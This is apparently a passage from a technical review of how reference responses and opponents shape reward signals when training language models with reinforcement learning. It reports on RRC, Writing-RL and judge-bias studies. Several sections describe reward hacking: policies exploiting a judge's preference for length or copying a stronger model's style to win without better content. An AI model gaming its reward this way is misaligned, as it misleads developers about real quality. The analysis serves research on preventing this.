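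It is also unclear whether Qwen-Plus was a stronger writer than the starting model. It scores 77.62 on WritingBench, well below the starting model's 83.71, although it scores higher on the paper's other two writing benchmarks. The starting model had trained on WritingBench's training set, which probably explains part of its lead. So the references that worked best may have been close to the policy's level, and the experiment is weaker evidence about clearly stronger models than the labels suggest.

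On the selected prompts, the grading model scored the best available answers about 9 points higher than the starting model's answers, compared with under 4 points higher on the full set. Selecting prompts this way raised the result from 85.91 to 86.98 when Qwen-Plus wrote the references. But it also made the best available answers unusually hard to beat, so using them as references might have done less damage on ordinary prompts.

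Rare wins explain why a model might stop improving, but not why it would get worse. If nearly every output loses, an accurate critic predicts losses and the updates are close to zero. The decline probably has another cause, such as an inaccurate critic early on, or wins that reflect the judge's errors. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, so it would have done little to limit how far the policy moved. Each setting also seems to have been trained only once, so this run may simply have gone badly.

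A stronger model's answers can also serve as examples to imitate, but for the model trained in *Writing-RL*, competing with them helped more. Fine-tuning the starting model on the high-quality references took its average over the three benchmarks from 82.17 to 82.00, while reinforcement learning with the schedule raised it to 84.49.

### Raising the reference after each win

The schedule gives each prompt its own sequence of references, ordered from weakest to strongest. The sequence includes the starting model's answer, which is usually among the weakest, so that the policy wins often enough at first. When an output beats the current reference, the prompt moves up to the next one. After a tie or a loss, the prompt keeps the same reference.

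The last row of the table isn't an exact comparison with the others. The runs with fixed references appear to use prompts from one dataset, while the scheduled run uses two. A better comparison trains on the same references in three ways:

| Order of references | WritingBench | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, with no schedule | 86.51 | 83.41 |
| Two fixed stages of difficulty | 86.40 | 83.83 |
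| Stronger reference after each win | 87.23 | 84.49 |

Compared with mixing the references, the schedule scores 0.7 points higher on WritingBench and 1.1 points higher on average. Repeated evaluations of the same model varied by a few tenths of a point, so the gain looks real for these models, but repeated training runs could vary more.

The policy's outputs probably weren't compared with many of the strongest references. Training took about 400 steps with 32 responses each, or 12,800 responses for 3,000 prompts, so each prompt came up about four times. With five references in the sequence, a prompt would reach the last one only if the policy's outputs won every comparison. If outputs won half their comparisons, a typical prompt would move up only twice. The schedule may have worked in large part because it avoided the hardest references, and a longer run would better test whether they become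 useful later.

Moving up after a single win also makes the schedule sensitive to luck. A judge's mistake can promote a prompt too early, and the schedule never moves it back down. This hardly matters when each prompt is visited four times, but it could with forty visits. Developers could require two wins, or move a prompt down after a series of losses.

Another drawback is that the training reward no longer measures progress. It can stay at 50% while the policy improves, because the references improve with it. Developers therefore need a separate evaluation against a fixed opponent. The changing references also affect the critic. If it sees only the prompt and the output, its predictions are too high right after a promotion.

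### Which opponents reveal differences

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers further evidence on how strong an opponent should be. Five judge models compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, about 866,000 comparisons in all, which gave a full ranking for each judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then used each model in turn as the only opponent and checked how well the resulting ranking matched the full one.

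They measured the match with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, τ ranged from a high of 0.957 with Gemma 3 27B as the opponent to a low of 0.818 with OpenAI's o3. Of the 231 pairs, 5 were in the wrong order with Gemma and 21 with o3.

Against a ranking based on human votes, τ ranged from 0.581 with the best opponent to 0.324 with the worst, which was again o3. The gap is 0.26, although the paper's text gives 0.19. The full tables for the five judges imply gaps between 0.16 and 0.30. The best and worst judges differed by 0.18 when they compared every pair, so choosing the opponent mattered about as much as choosing the judge.

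The worst opponent for all five judges, o3, was also the strongest model according to DeepSeek-V3. Weak opponents did poorly too, so plotting τ against the opponent's strength gives an inverted U. The explanation is saturation, as o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative if two models get different verdicts against the same opponent. With o3 as the opponent, 45% of comparisons were informative, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the highest share of any opponent.

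A prompt helps to train a policy only if the verdicts on two of the policy's outputs differ, just as it helps to rank two models only if their verdicts differ. With win-or-lose rewards and a win rate of p, the two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at a win rate of 50%, 18% at 10% and 4% at 2%. The variance of the rewards is half this probability.

The benefit of graded verdicts should carry over as well. The judges distinguished slight losses from clear ones. On about 250 prompts, at least one model didn't lose to o3. If only those prompts had been informative, the informative share would have been at most 33%. At least 12 of the 45 percentage points therefore come from prompts where every model lost to o3 but some lost by less.

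The percentages would probably be different in training. The 22 models differ from one another much more than eight outputs from one policy do, so a very strong reference may waste more comparisons than o3 did here.

The best level of difficulty may also be higher in training than in ranking. A policy improves during training, while the models in a ranking don't change, so a reference that is well matched to the policy at the start will be too easy later. Don-Yehiya and colleagues say that the best opponent is close in ability to the models being compared and has to change with them. This supports starting with a reference somewhat above the policy's level, or raising the reference's level during training as *Writing-RL* does.

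The study also doesn't establish what developers should train for. The correct ranking of models doesn't depend on the reference used to measure them, but in training with win-or-lose rewards, the reference helps define the objective. A mid-level reference may give a clearer signal but reward answers that are merely adequate.

Their method for choosing an opponent is easy to adapt. They found that ten prompts and three models were enough to predict fairly well which opponents would be informative. Before a training run, developers could sample eight outputs for each of a few hundred prompts, compare them with several candidate references, and see which reference produces the largest spread in scores among outputs for the same prompt.

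### The judge's taste for another model's style

A reference from another model has its own style, and the judge may score that style higher for reasons unrelated to quality. The effect on training depends on whether the policy can copy the features that raise the score.

Suppose the policy would win 10% of its comparisons under a fair judge, and a preference for the reference's style lowers every output's log-odds of winning by one. The win rate falls to 4%, and the share of wasted groups rises from 43% to 73%. This slows training but favors no output over another. But if the policy can learn the style, an output that uses it avoids the penalty and wins two and a half times as often, without any improvement in content. For a small model, copying a larger one's headings and tone is much easier than matching its knowledge.

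Judges that favor their own writing are a likely source of this problem. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate their own outputs too high, while Llama 3 8B rates its own too low. *UDA* (2025) finds that judges' ratings of their own Arena-Hard answers differ from other judges' ratings by −38% to +90%.

Some of this could reflect real quality, since a good judge may also be a good writer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures the bias relative to separate judgments used as a proxy for true quality, and identifies text style as one factor. The bias can also extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies in which judges favored models from their own family, though *Play Favorites* found no such bias for Llama or Mistral.

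Developers can reduce the risk by taking the judge and the reference from different model families. In its comparison of references, *Writing-RL* used Qwen-Plus as both the judge and one of the writers. If Qwen-Plus favors its own text, its references were harder to beat than their quality alone would make them. Replacing it with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge gave nearly the same average for the full method, 84.30 instead of 84.49. That is reassuring about the method, but *Writing-RL* didn't repeat the comparison of references with the new judge.

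Training the judge can also introduce bias. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* describes training one on pairs of answers from a strong and a weak model, after filtering the pairs with a checklist. If the strong model has a recognizable style, the judge can learn to recognize that style instead of quality. The filter ensures that the winning answer is better, but it doesn't remove differences in style between the two answers.

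Length is the best documented problem. MiniMax found that its judge scored longer answers higher even when shorter ones were better. More varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the judge's architecture often failed to stop the policy from exploiting this. MiniMax therefore monitored output length during training and recalibrated the judge whenever outputs grew longer without getting better. Reflection penalized final answers in proportion to their length.

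If rewards are win-or-lose and the judge gives credit for length, a long reference puts short outputs at a disadvantage, and the policy can win more often by writing as much as the reference does. Developers could choose references of about the length they want from the policy, or give the stronger model a length limit.

### Reward scores for unfamiliar text

A reward model scores each text separately, but it can also score the stronger model's answer too high or too low. It usually learns from comparisons between answers by a few particular models, and the stronger model may not be among them.

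Underrating the stronger model's answer matters when the method uses a shaping function. Suppose the answer is 3 points better than a typical output, but the reward model scores it only 1 point higher. The typical output's predicted win rate against it is then 27% instead of 5%, and the shaped reward levels off well before the policy matches the stronger model. References from the SFT model reduce this risk, at least early in training, because the reward model makes similar errors on the outputs and the references.

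The evidence that familiarity matters is indirect. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) presents a reward model that adapts to the policy during training. With GRPO, it gave length-corrected win rates 2.9 to 4.1 percentage points higher than those from a conventional reward model with additional training. But the new model also uses extra information about the meaning of the text, so adapting to the policy may account for only part of the gain.

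A reward model that is accurate on existing data may still misjudge pairs in which the policy wrote one text and a stronger model wrote the other. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses an evaluator of stories that agrees with labels based on readers' votes in 79% of held-out pairs, but notes that this doesn't establish agreement with people on stories that a policy writes after training. Developers can ask people to compare a few hundred pairs of policy and stronger-model texts, then check whether the reward model predicts the same win rate.

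## The dataset response that people preferred

A preference dataset contains, for every prompt, a response that somebody chose over another. Using that response as the reference requires no sampling or stronger model. OpenAI's early projects did something similar with human-written responses, but used only their average score.

### One shift for all prompts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Their dataset, TL;DR, pairs each post with a short summary by its author. After training the reward model, they shifted its outputs so that these summaries "achieve a mean score of 0". Ouyang and colleagues used the same phrase for the contractors' demonstrations used to train InstructGPT.

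In both cases the score is

r(x, y) − average of r(x′, y_human) over all prompts x′.

Subtracting the same number for every prompt leaves the differences between prompt offsets unchanged. But it makes the overall average interpretable, since a positive average means the policy outscores the human writers on the same prompts.

Rafailov and colleagues say that earlier projects subtracted the reward of a human-written completion, which suggests a separate number for each prompt. If they meant these two projects, their description doesn't match the papers' wording.

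### A separate reference for each prompt

The per-prompt version sets b(x) = r(x, y_w), where y_w is the response that people preferred for prompt x. With this choice, C(x) cancels exactly. The reward model scores y_w only once, whereas Wang and colleagues' method needs 64 new samples for each prompt.

The dataset response also doesn't change when developers retrain the SFT model, so win rates against it remain comparable between projects as long as the reward model also stays the same. A reference generated by the SFT model changes with each new SFT model, so a 60% win rate in one project can mean something else in the next.

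This reference is only partly tied to human judgment, because a person chose the response but the reward model scores it. If the score is wrong, the person's choice doesn't correct it.

### How high winning a comparison sets the bar

Suppose both responses in a pair come from the SFT model, and the rewards of its responses to the prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If labelers always pick the response with the higher reward, the preferred response's reward is on average σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, above the model's mean.

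Real labelers are less reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the winner's average lead is σ²(1 − A), where A is the probability that two labelers agree on a pair. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time, which implies that σ is about 1.7 reward points and that a fifth of the labels go to the response with the lower reward. The winner's average lead is then 0.45σ. This is only a rough estimate because it assumes that labelers disagree only by chance and that a single model wrote both responses.

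Some datasets rank more than two responses, which raises the bar:

| Reference | Average height above the SFT mean |
|---|---|
| Random response | 0 |
| Winner of a pair, 73% agreement | 0.45σ |
| Winner of a pair, perfect labels | 0.56σ |
| Best of four, perfect labels | 1.03σ |
| Best of nine, perfect labels | 1.49σ |

This selection effect can be useful. The best of four responses scores, on average, almost exactly at the 85th percentile that Wang and colleagues recommend, although its score varies from prompt to prompt by about 0.7σ. The winner of a pair is easier to beat. With perfect labels, a fresh SFT response beats it a third of the time, so the policy has room to improve but still wins often enough to learn.

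The effect becomes a problem when developers overlook it. A policy that scores the same as the preferred responses is already better than the average SFT response. If the dataset ranks four responses to some prompts and nine to others, as InstructGPT's did, the reference score is almost half a standard deviation higher on the prompts with nine, for reasons unrelated to the prompts themselves.

A label also records only that people preferred one response to another, and both may be bad. Even with perfect labels, the preferred response falls below the SFT model's median in a quarter of pairs, because both responses do. On a hard question, both may be wrong.

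Human-written references aren't always good either. On CNN/DailyMail, a standard dataset of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. On the Reddit posts, labelers gave 23% of the reference summaries the top score of 7, compared with 45% of the summaries from the best trained model.

Keeping only pairs with confident labels removes some mislabeled pairs, but a labeler can be very confident that a poor answer is better than a dreadful one. To make sure that the reference is good, developers also need to rate the preferred response on its own.

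### Who happened to answer

Most of this arithmetic assumes that one model wrote both responses, but preference datasets often mix sources. Stiennon and colleagues drew their pairs from the current policy, the initial policy, the Reddit posters' summaries and various baselines.

When the sources differ a lot in quality, the winner mainly reflects the better one. If one writer's average is 2σ above the other's, the better writer nearly always wins, so the winner averages only 0.05σ above that writer's own average. The bar for a prompt then depends on which two sources the developers happened to pair.

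Suppose two prompts have the same offset and the policy's output has a reward of 1 on both. On the first prompt, the preferred response was chosen from the outputs of two weak models and has a reward of −1. On the second, one of the models was strong, and the preferred response has a reward of 3. Subtracting the preferred response's reward from the policy's and applying a sigmoid gives 0.88 on the first prompt and 0.12 on the second. The scores differ only because of which models were compared, so centering has added the kind of arbitrary difference between prompts that it was meant to remove.

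If the dataset records who wrote each response, developers can take references from a single source, but this leaves them with fewer prompts. They could also estimate how much higher each source's responses score than the SFT model's on average, and subtract that difference from the reference reward. This would correct for average differences between sources, but not for variation in a source's quality across topics.

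### Responses the reward model has already seen

The reward model may have trained on the same preferred responses that now serve as references. Its training loss keeps falling as the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows, so a model that memorizes a pair can widen the gap beyond what the difference in quality justifies. The preferred response then gets a higher reward than an equally good new response would.

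Memorization is a practical risk. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. They solved this by processing all pairs from a prompt together.

Suppose the reward model overrates every preferred response in the dataset by one point. If the score is the output's reward minus the reference's, every score drops by one point, which does no harm. If that difference is passed through a sigmoid, an output as good as the reference scores 0.27 instead of 0.5. By delaying saturation, the error could help a policy that already beats most references, but that isn't a good reason to choose an overrated reference. In practice, the size of the error would also vary between prompts.

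Other evidence of overfitting is indirect. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the pairs in a popular reward model benchmark that shouldn't affect which response is better. In one case, swapping the answer formats of right and wrong mathematical solutions cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. They suspect that overfitting explains part of the high scores on the original benchmark. The drop in accuracy shows that rewards can depend heavily on surface form, but not whether reward models overrate responses from their own training data.

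Developers could check for this directly, with little extra work, by holding some comparisons out of reward model training and seeing whether preferred responses outscore fresh SFT samples by more in the training set than in the held-out set. They could also avoid the overlap by splitting the data between reward model training and PPO, as Wang and colleagues did. To use every prompt, developers could train a reward model on each half of the data and score each prompt's outputs and reference with the model that wasn't trained on that prompt.

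### Matching the preferred response

Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment of keeping the sigmoid or log-sigmoid fixed and replacing an SFT sample with the preferred response as the reference. So far, the case for this reference and most of the objections to it rest on reasoning rather than experiments.

The closest test comes from Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on about 22,000 Reddit posts, each with the summary that labelers had preferred with high confidence. The score was

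−(r(x, y) − r(x, y_w))².

The prompt offset cancels, but the policy now gets the best score by matching the preferred summary's reward. An output two points above that reward scores as badly as one two points below it.

| Training | Average reward | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred summaries themselves | 4.14 | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on them | 0.03 | 44 |
| Maximizing the raw reward | 5.64 | 95 |
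| Raw reward with a tuned KL penalty | 3.92 | 136 |
| Matching the preferred summary's reward | 4.17 | 138 |

The policy reached the target almost exactly, without a search for the right KL weight. But a judge model rated all three reinforcement-learning policies at least 0.96 out of 1 for success, factuality and naturalness. Maximizing the raw reward caused no visible reward hacking on this task, so there was none for matching to prevent. Matching was more useful for movie reviews, where the reference was the rest of a real review. Maximizing the raw reward on that task brought naturalness close to zero, while matching kept it about as high as supervised fine-tuning did.

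Matching the reward guarantees little about the text. The policy's summaries scored the same as the preferred ones but were more than three times as long. Rita and colleagues fixed this by adding length as a second quantity to match, which brought the average down to 39 tokens.

Their reward model was trained on preferences from the same Reddit dataset, so the overlap problem may be present. The preferred summaries scored 4.1 points above those of a model fine-tuned to imitate them, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 98%. Some of that gap is real, since the judge also rated the fine-tuned model's summaries clearly lower, but the experiment can't separate the real difference from any effect of the overlap.

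Matching the reference makes sense when developers trust it more than they trust high rewards. If the reference is mediocre, matching it would teach a strong policy to write worse.

### When the policy outgrows the dataset

As early as 2020, labelers preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the reference summaries written by the Reddit posters in 61% of comparisons. Even after the researchers controlled for length, their 6.7-billion-parameter policy won about 65% of comparisons.

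Preferred responses from older models are probably even easier to beat. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that reached a length-controlled win rate of 73% against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval. DeepSeek-V3 reached 85%. Many preference datasets contain answers from models weaker than GPT-4, so a strong 2026 policy would likely beat nearly all of them, and a sigmoid score would be saturated from the first training step.

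Skilled human writing is much harder to beat. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell et al., 2026) compared models with published short stories on held-out prompts, using Gemini 3 Flash to judge pairs of stories. The resulting Elo ratings imply that the human stories would beat those of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, about 90% of the time, but would lose to those of GPT-5.4 roughly 65% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a small policy still has much room to improve against these stories.

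### Human writers as training opponents

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a policy against expert answers, including poems written by humans. A critic sees one expert answer and one from the policy, and must identify the expert's or declare a tie. The critic earns a reward for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns one when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Both get partial credit for a tie. The same language model is both critic and policy, so the critic improves along with the policy.

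GPT-5 then compared the models' poems with the expert poems. The 7-billion-parameter starting model won 1.2% of comparisons, supervised fine-tuning on the expert poems raised this to 5.9%, and the adversarial method reached 25%. At the start of training, a fixed judge as strict as GPT-5 giving win-or-lose rewards would have marked all eight outputs as losses in about nine in ten groups. A critic that begins at the policy's own level is easier to fool, which may be why the method could use such strong poems as opponents.

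Cai and colleagues describe the tie option as crucial. Removing it lowered a smaller model's accuracy on mathematics from 41.3% to 38.6%, but each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the evidence is weak. The method also has a different target from an ordinary win rate. The critic is rewarded for recognizing the expert's response, so the policy learns to write responses that are indistinguishable from the expert's, and a better but recognizably different response could be penalized.

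Rajendhran and colleagues also used human stories in training. For each prompt, they grouped five stories written by the policy with one published human story, and Gemini 3 Flash scored all six against a detailed rubric. The group's mean and standard deviation came from the policy's five stories alone, so the human story didn't affect how the method scored them. The human story received its own advantage, scaled down to 40% after a short warm-up, which made the policy more likely to write that story. It therefore served as an example to imitate rather than as a reference response.

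The gain over ordinary GRPO was small. With GPT-5.4 as the evaluator, the rubric score rose from 49.7 to 52.1, and from 37.7 to 44.1 on stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words. The starting model scored 18.5 and the human stories 68.7. Each method was trained only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

A reference response that sounds human-written may come from a model. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline that rewards outputs for beating a "high-quality reference response". GPT-4o wrote those responses, so the result belongs with the evidence on stronger models. The baseline raised the average benchmark score by about 4 points for both trained models, compared with having the judge rate each output from 1 to 10. Creative writing scores fell slightly for both. GPT-4o also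 judged the benchmarks, which may have favored policies trained to beat its answers.

### How a reference affects the judge

The preferred response can also show a pairwise judge what a good answer might contain, which can make the verdict more or less accurate.

Shi and colleagues tested this by giving judges a separate reference to use while comparing two other responses. Across 11 judges and five datasets with human labels, references from GPT-4o raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1%, and the weaker judges mostly gained more. Human-edited references also helped frontier models judge a set of deliberately misleading comparisons.

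They then used such judges to choose training pairs for two models. With references from DeepSeek-V3, the Llama model scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 67.5 when the judge had no reference. With references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it scored 44.4, compared with 42.6 when the judge had none. Most of the drop between the two sets occurred before the judge was involved, because the model had first been trained to imitate the references. On Arena-Hard, giving the judge the weaker references brought the larger gain, 16.6 points compared with 4.9. Better references gave better models, but the experiment doesn't show that they always help the judge more.

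Results for open-ended writing conflict. In *RAVEL* (2026), removing a high-quality reference reduced a judge's agreement with people from 92% to 56% when models wrote whole texts. That is close to what guessing between two responses would achieve, and much worse than Shi and colleagues' judges did without references. Perhaps the judging procedure relied too heavily on a reference to work properly without one.

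*Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) reports that references helped its judge on tasks with a narrow range of right answers, but made little difference or hurt on open-ended tasks. A reference can lead the judge to mark down a good response that takes a different approach. References improved the judge's agreement with people on a benchmark whose references were GPT-4 drafts refined by humans, but made almost no difference on one whose references were unedited GPT-4 responses. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but the contrast matters for preference datasets because labelers usually pick a response without correcting it.

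## Several opponents, including the policy's own samples

The policy's own outputs improve as it trains, while SFT samples, a stronger model's answers and dataset responses come from sources that stay the same. In a group of eight outputs to one prompt, each output has seven possible opponents, so developers don't need to collect any references. A reward model scores each output once, and comparing the scores takes almost no compute. A pairwise judge requires another language model call for every comparison, so developers have to decide how many opponents to compare each output with.

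### References that move with the policy

When a reward model scores the outputs, the natural moving reference is the average reward of the other outputs in the group. GRPO in effect already subtracts this average.

A pairwise judge needs a text to compare each output against. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines an output's reward as the judge's probability of preferring it to one generated response, averaged over both orders of presentation. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues) uses a similar reward as its baseline, with the current policy's greedy response as the opponent.

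*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) picks one output from the group at random and compares the others with it. An output gets 1 if it wins every vote and −1 otherwise, and this number is used directly as its advantage. As *Open Rubric System* (2026) points out, using a single opponent makes the number of judge calls grow in proportion to the size of the group instead of its square. Eight outputs need seven comparisons instead of 28.

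But a random opponent can be a poor one. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, it is the best or worst of the eight outputs in a quarter of groups, and the other seven then all get the same reward. Jia and colleagues don't subtract the group's average reward, so such a group pushes all seven outputs up or down together, whatever their quality. These pushes cancel out over many groups but add noise.

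Their model improved steadily and was less prone to reward hacking than one trained with GRPO on a reward model. But they also replaced the reward model with a pairwise judge, so we can't tell how much the moving opponent contributed.

In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) split each group into random pairs and judge every pair in both orders. They drop a pair if the verdict changes with the order. Each remaining pair has one winner and one loser, so a group never has only wins or only losses. The drawback is that a good output can lose because it was paired with a better one. In a group of eight, the second-best output has a one-in-seven chance of being paired with the best.

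The most thorough method compares every pair and uses each output's win rate as its reward.

### What win rates within a group leave out

When a policy's samples are compared with each other, each win for one output is a loss for another, so without ties the average win rate is one half for every policy and prompt. The reward can't saturate, because an improvement in the policy also improves its opponents. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that opponents close in ability to the models being compared are the most informative, and the policy's own samples always meet that condition.

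For the same reason, the average reward stays at one half throughout training, so it does not measure progress. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains on the results of tournaments within each group. It therefore uses the reward curve only to check that the reward computation works, and measures progress with a separate benchmark.

The scores also stop reflecting prompt difficulty. If the judge is consistent, eight outputs compared with each other always have different win counts, from 0 to 7. GRPO turns these into advantages from −1.53 to 1.53, whether the outputs are eight eulogies of very different quality or eight nearly identical answers about the capital of Australia. The ranking of the capital answers mostly reflects trivial differences or arbitrary choices by the judge, but it influences the policy as much as the ranking of the eulogies. Allowing ties, or dropping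 inconsistent verdicts as Cao and colleagues do, reduces this problem.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) objects more generally to training the opponent to raise its own win rate too. One side's gain is then the other's loss, but satisfying people's preferences doesn't require this conflict, since both sides could improve.

### Ranking-based reward construction

*RRC*, short for ranking-based reward construction, compares moving and fixed opponents fairly directly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on about 7,500 prompts, sampling eight outputs for each. They tested three rewards:

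- the judge's probability that the output beats the current policy's greedy response;
- the number of other outputs in the group that it beats;
- the number of fixed references that it beats, out of eight responses sampled from a reference policy before training.

The table shows results with an 8-billion-parameter judge and a policy that reasons before it answers. The AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard v2.0 scores are win rates against GPT-4's answers, and WildBench scores run from 0 to 100.

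| Reward | Comparisons per prompt | Training time | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no reinforcement learning | – | – | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 |
| Greedy response | 8 | 10.5 hours | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Others in the group | 28 | 13.2 hours | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| Eight fixed references | 64 | 10.6 hours | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |

Both methods with several opponents did better than the method that used only the greedy response, especially on WildBench. More judge calls alone don't explain the difference. In a test with a smaller judge, Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the greedy-response method as many calls as the ranking methods by repeating each comparison. Its AlpacaEval score was 32.8 with a majority vote and 30.1 with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4 for wins within the group and 35.8 for wins over fixed references. Repeating a comparison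 makes the verdict more reliable, but it does little to separate two outputs that both beat the same opponent.

The choice between moving and fixed opponents mattered less. The fixed references scored higher in 14 of 18 comparisons, which covered three combinations of policy and judge, each with and without reasoning, on the three chat benchmarks. No gap exceeded two points. The fixed references may be slightly better, but the evidence is weak, because an AlpacaEval score has a standard error of about 1.7 points with 805 prompts, and the 18 comparisons come from only six pairs of training runs.

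Fixed references need fewer judge calls than comparing outputs with each other only if there are few references, though the paper presents them as the more efficient method. By its formulas, m outputs need m(m − 1)/2 comparisons among themselves and m · n with n references. For groups of eight outputs, fixed references save judge calls only if there are three or fewer. The main experiments used eight, which required 64 comparisons per group instead of 28. Training with fixed references was still faster, so the time saved must come from something else, perhaps how the software schedules the judge calls.

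Adding references helped at first, and 8 or 16 gave most of the gain. With 256, performance leveled off or fell slightly. The paper suggests that so many references become redundant, which explains a plateau but not a decline. The reward's scale may also be a cause. Each win adds 0.1 to the reward, so 256 wins add 25.6, while correct formatting adds 1. Unless each win counted for less in the runs with 256 references, the formatting bonus would have become negligible. In a separate test with opponents from the group, performance also declined when each win was worth more than 1.

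### The argument against moving references

*RRC* argues in an appendix that references should not come from the current policy. If they do, each update improves both the outputs and the references they are scored against, so the reward for a given text can fall even though the text hasn't changed. This adds a "baseline drift" term to the gradient, which the appendix says makes training noisier and less stable.

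We can check this by writing out the gradient. Let P(a, b) be the probability that the judge prefers a to b, with P(a, b) + P(b, a) = 1. If outputs and opponents both come from the policy π, the average reward is

J = Σ π(a) π(b) P(a, b) = ½,

and its gradient is

Σ ∇π(a) π(b) P(a, b) + Σ π(a) ∇π(b) P(a, b) = 0.

The left-hand sum trains the policy to beat its current opponents. The right-hand sum is the drift term, and it exactly cancels the left-hand sum.

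But GRPO treats the opponents as fixed, so its update doesn't include the drift term or any noise from it. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its average update is the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* identifies a smaller side effect. If developers add another reward, such as a formatting bonus, win rates in groups of eight get 8/7 of the weight they would have with fixed opponents.

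The argument is correct that the target moves, but this does little harm if the judge is consistent. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a better output has a higher win rate than a worse one against any opponent. Stronger opponents change the size of the gap between the two win rates but not its direction. A critic would have to keep adjusting to the falling rewards, but GRPO has no critic.

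There is a better argument for fixed references, which the appendix doesn't make. When rewards within a group are close together, an output's average win probability is approximately

½ + (r_i − average reward of the others)/4.

This is a straight line, so training acts like optimizing the raw reward with a KL weight of about 4β, however far the policy has moved. The signal stays strong, but it doesn't saturate as it would with a fixed reference, so only the KL penalty limits reward hacking.

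The experiments were probably too short to show either effect. On AlpacaEval, the win rate of the policy trained against fixed references rose from 27.4% to 39.4%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a win rate of about 63% against the SFT model. If the references came from the SFT model or one like it, the policy was still far from beating them nearly every time, so the main advantage of moving opponents could not have appeared. A better test would use the same number of opponents from the SFT model and from the current policy, and continue until the policy beat the SFT model nearly every time.

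### When the best output depends on the opponent

A reward model gives each response one number, so its preferences can't go round in a circle. A pairwise judge's preferences can. Suppose a judge prefers whichever response is better on at least two of three criteria, and three responses rank as follows:

| Response | Accuracy | Style | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
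| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Suppose a judge prefers response A to B for accuracy and brevity, B to C for accuracy and style, and C to A for style and brevity. If A is the fixed reference, only C beats it, so the policy learns to write C. With B as the reference it learns A, and with C it learns B. Each of these policies would have a perfect win rate against its own reference, but none beats both of the others.

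If all three responses serve as opponents, each beats one, loses to one and ties with itself, so they get equal scores. Equal scores seem to describe the judge's preferences more fairly than any single comparison does.

Opponents sampled from the current policy can make it cycle instead. A policy that mostly writes A learns to write C, then B, and then A again. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* explains, GRPO's update for such rewards isn't in general the gradient of any objective, so the policy isn't guaranteed to settle. The appendix's concern about a moving target is justified in this case.

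Some researchers design their algorithms to handle cyclic preferences. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) aims for the von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, this is an even mixture of A, B and C. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) calls the same target the "minimax winner". In its tests with three options and a learned reward model, the policy could settle early on an arbitrary option instead of the mixture if the reward model was updated too rarely.

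*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often real judges have cyclic preferences by comparing 20 language models on the AlpacaEval prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, verdicts on three models' responses to the same prompt were cyclic in 4% of cases when the models clearly differed in ability, and in 8% when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share was between 21% and 23% regardless of how similar the models were.

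Position bias causes some of the cycles. Judging each pair in both orders, instead of choosing one order at random, reduced GPT-4 Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44%. Some remained even where the order didn't change any verdict. Asking the judge to reason first reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and so did allowing it to declare ties.

Outputs from one policy are similar to each other, so the 8% figure is probably more relevant for training. A group of eight contains 56 sets of three. If 8% of them were cyclic, an average group would have four or five cycles. *RRC* removes cycles by looking for the ranking that agrees with as many of the judge's votes as possible. Without this step, AlpacaEval scores were 0.6 points lower with the smaller judge and 1.9 lower with the larger one. The step makes sense if a cycle comes from a judging error, but if the cycle reflects a real conflict between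 criteria, as in the example, the step creates a ranking where there should be a tie.

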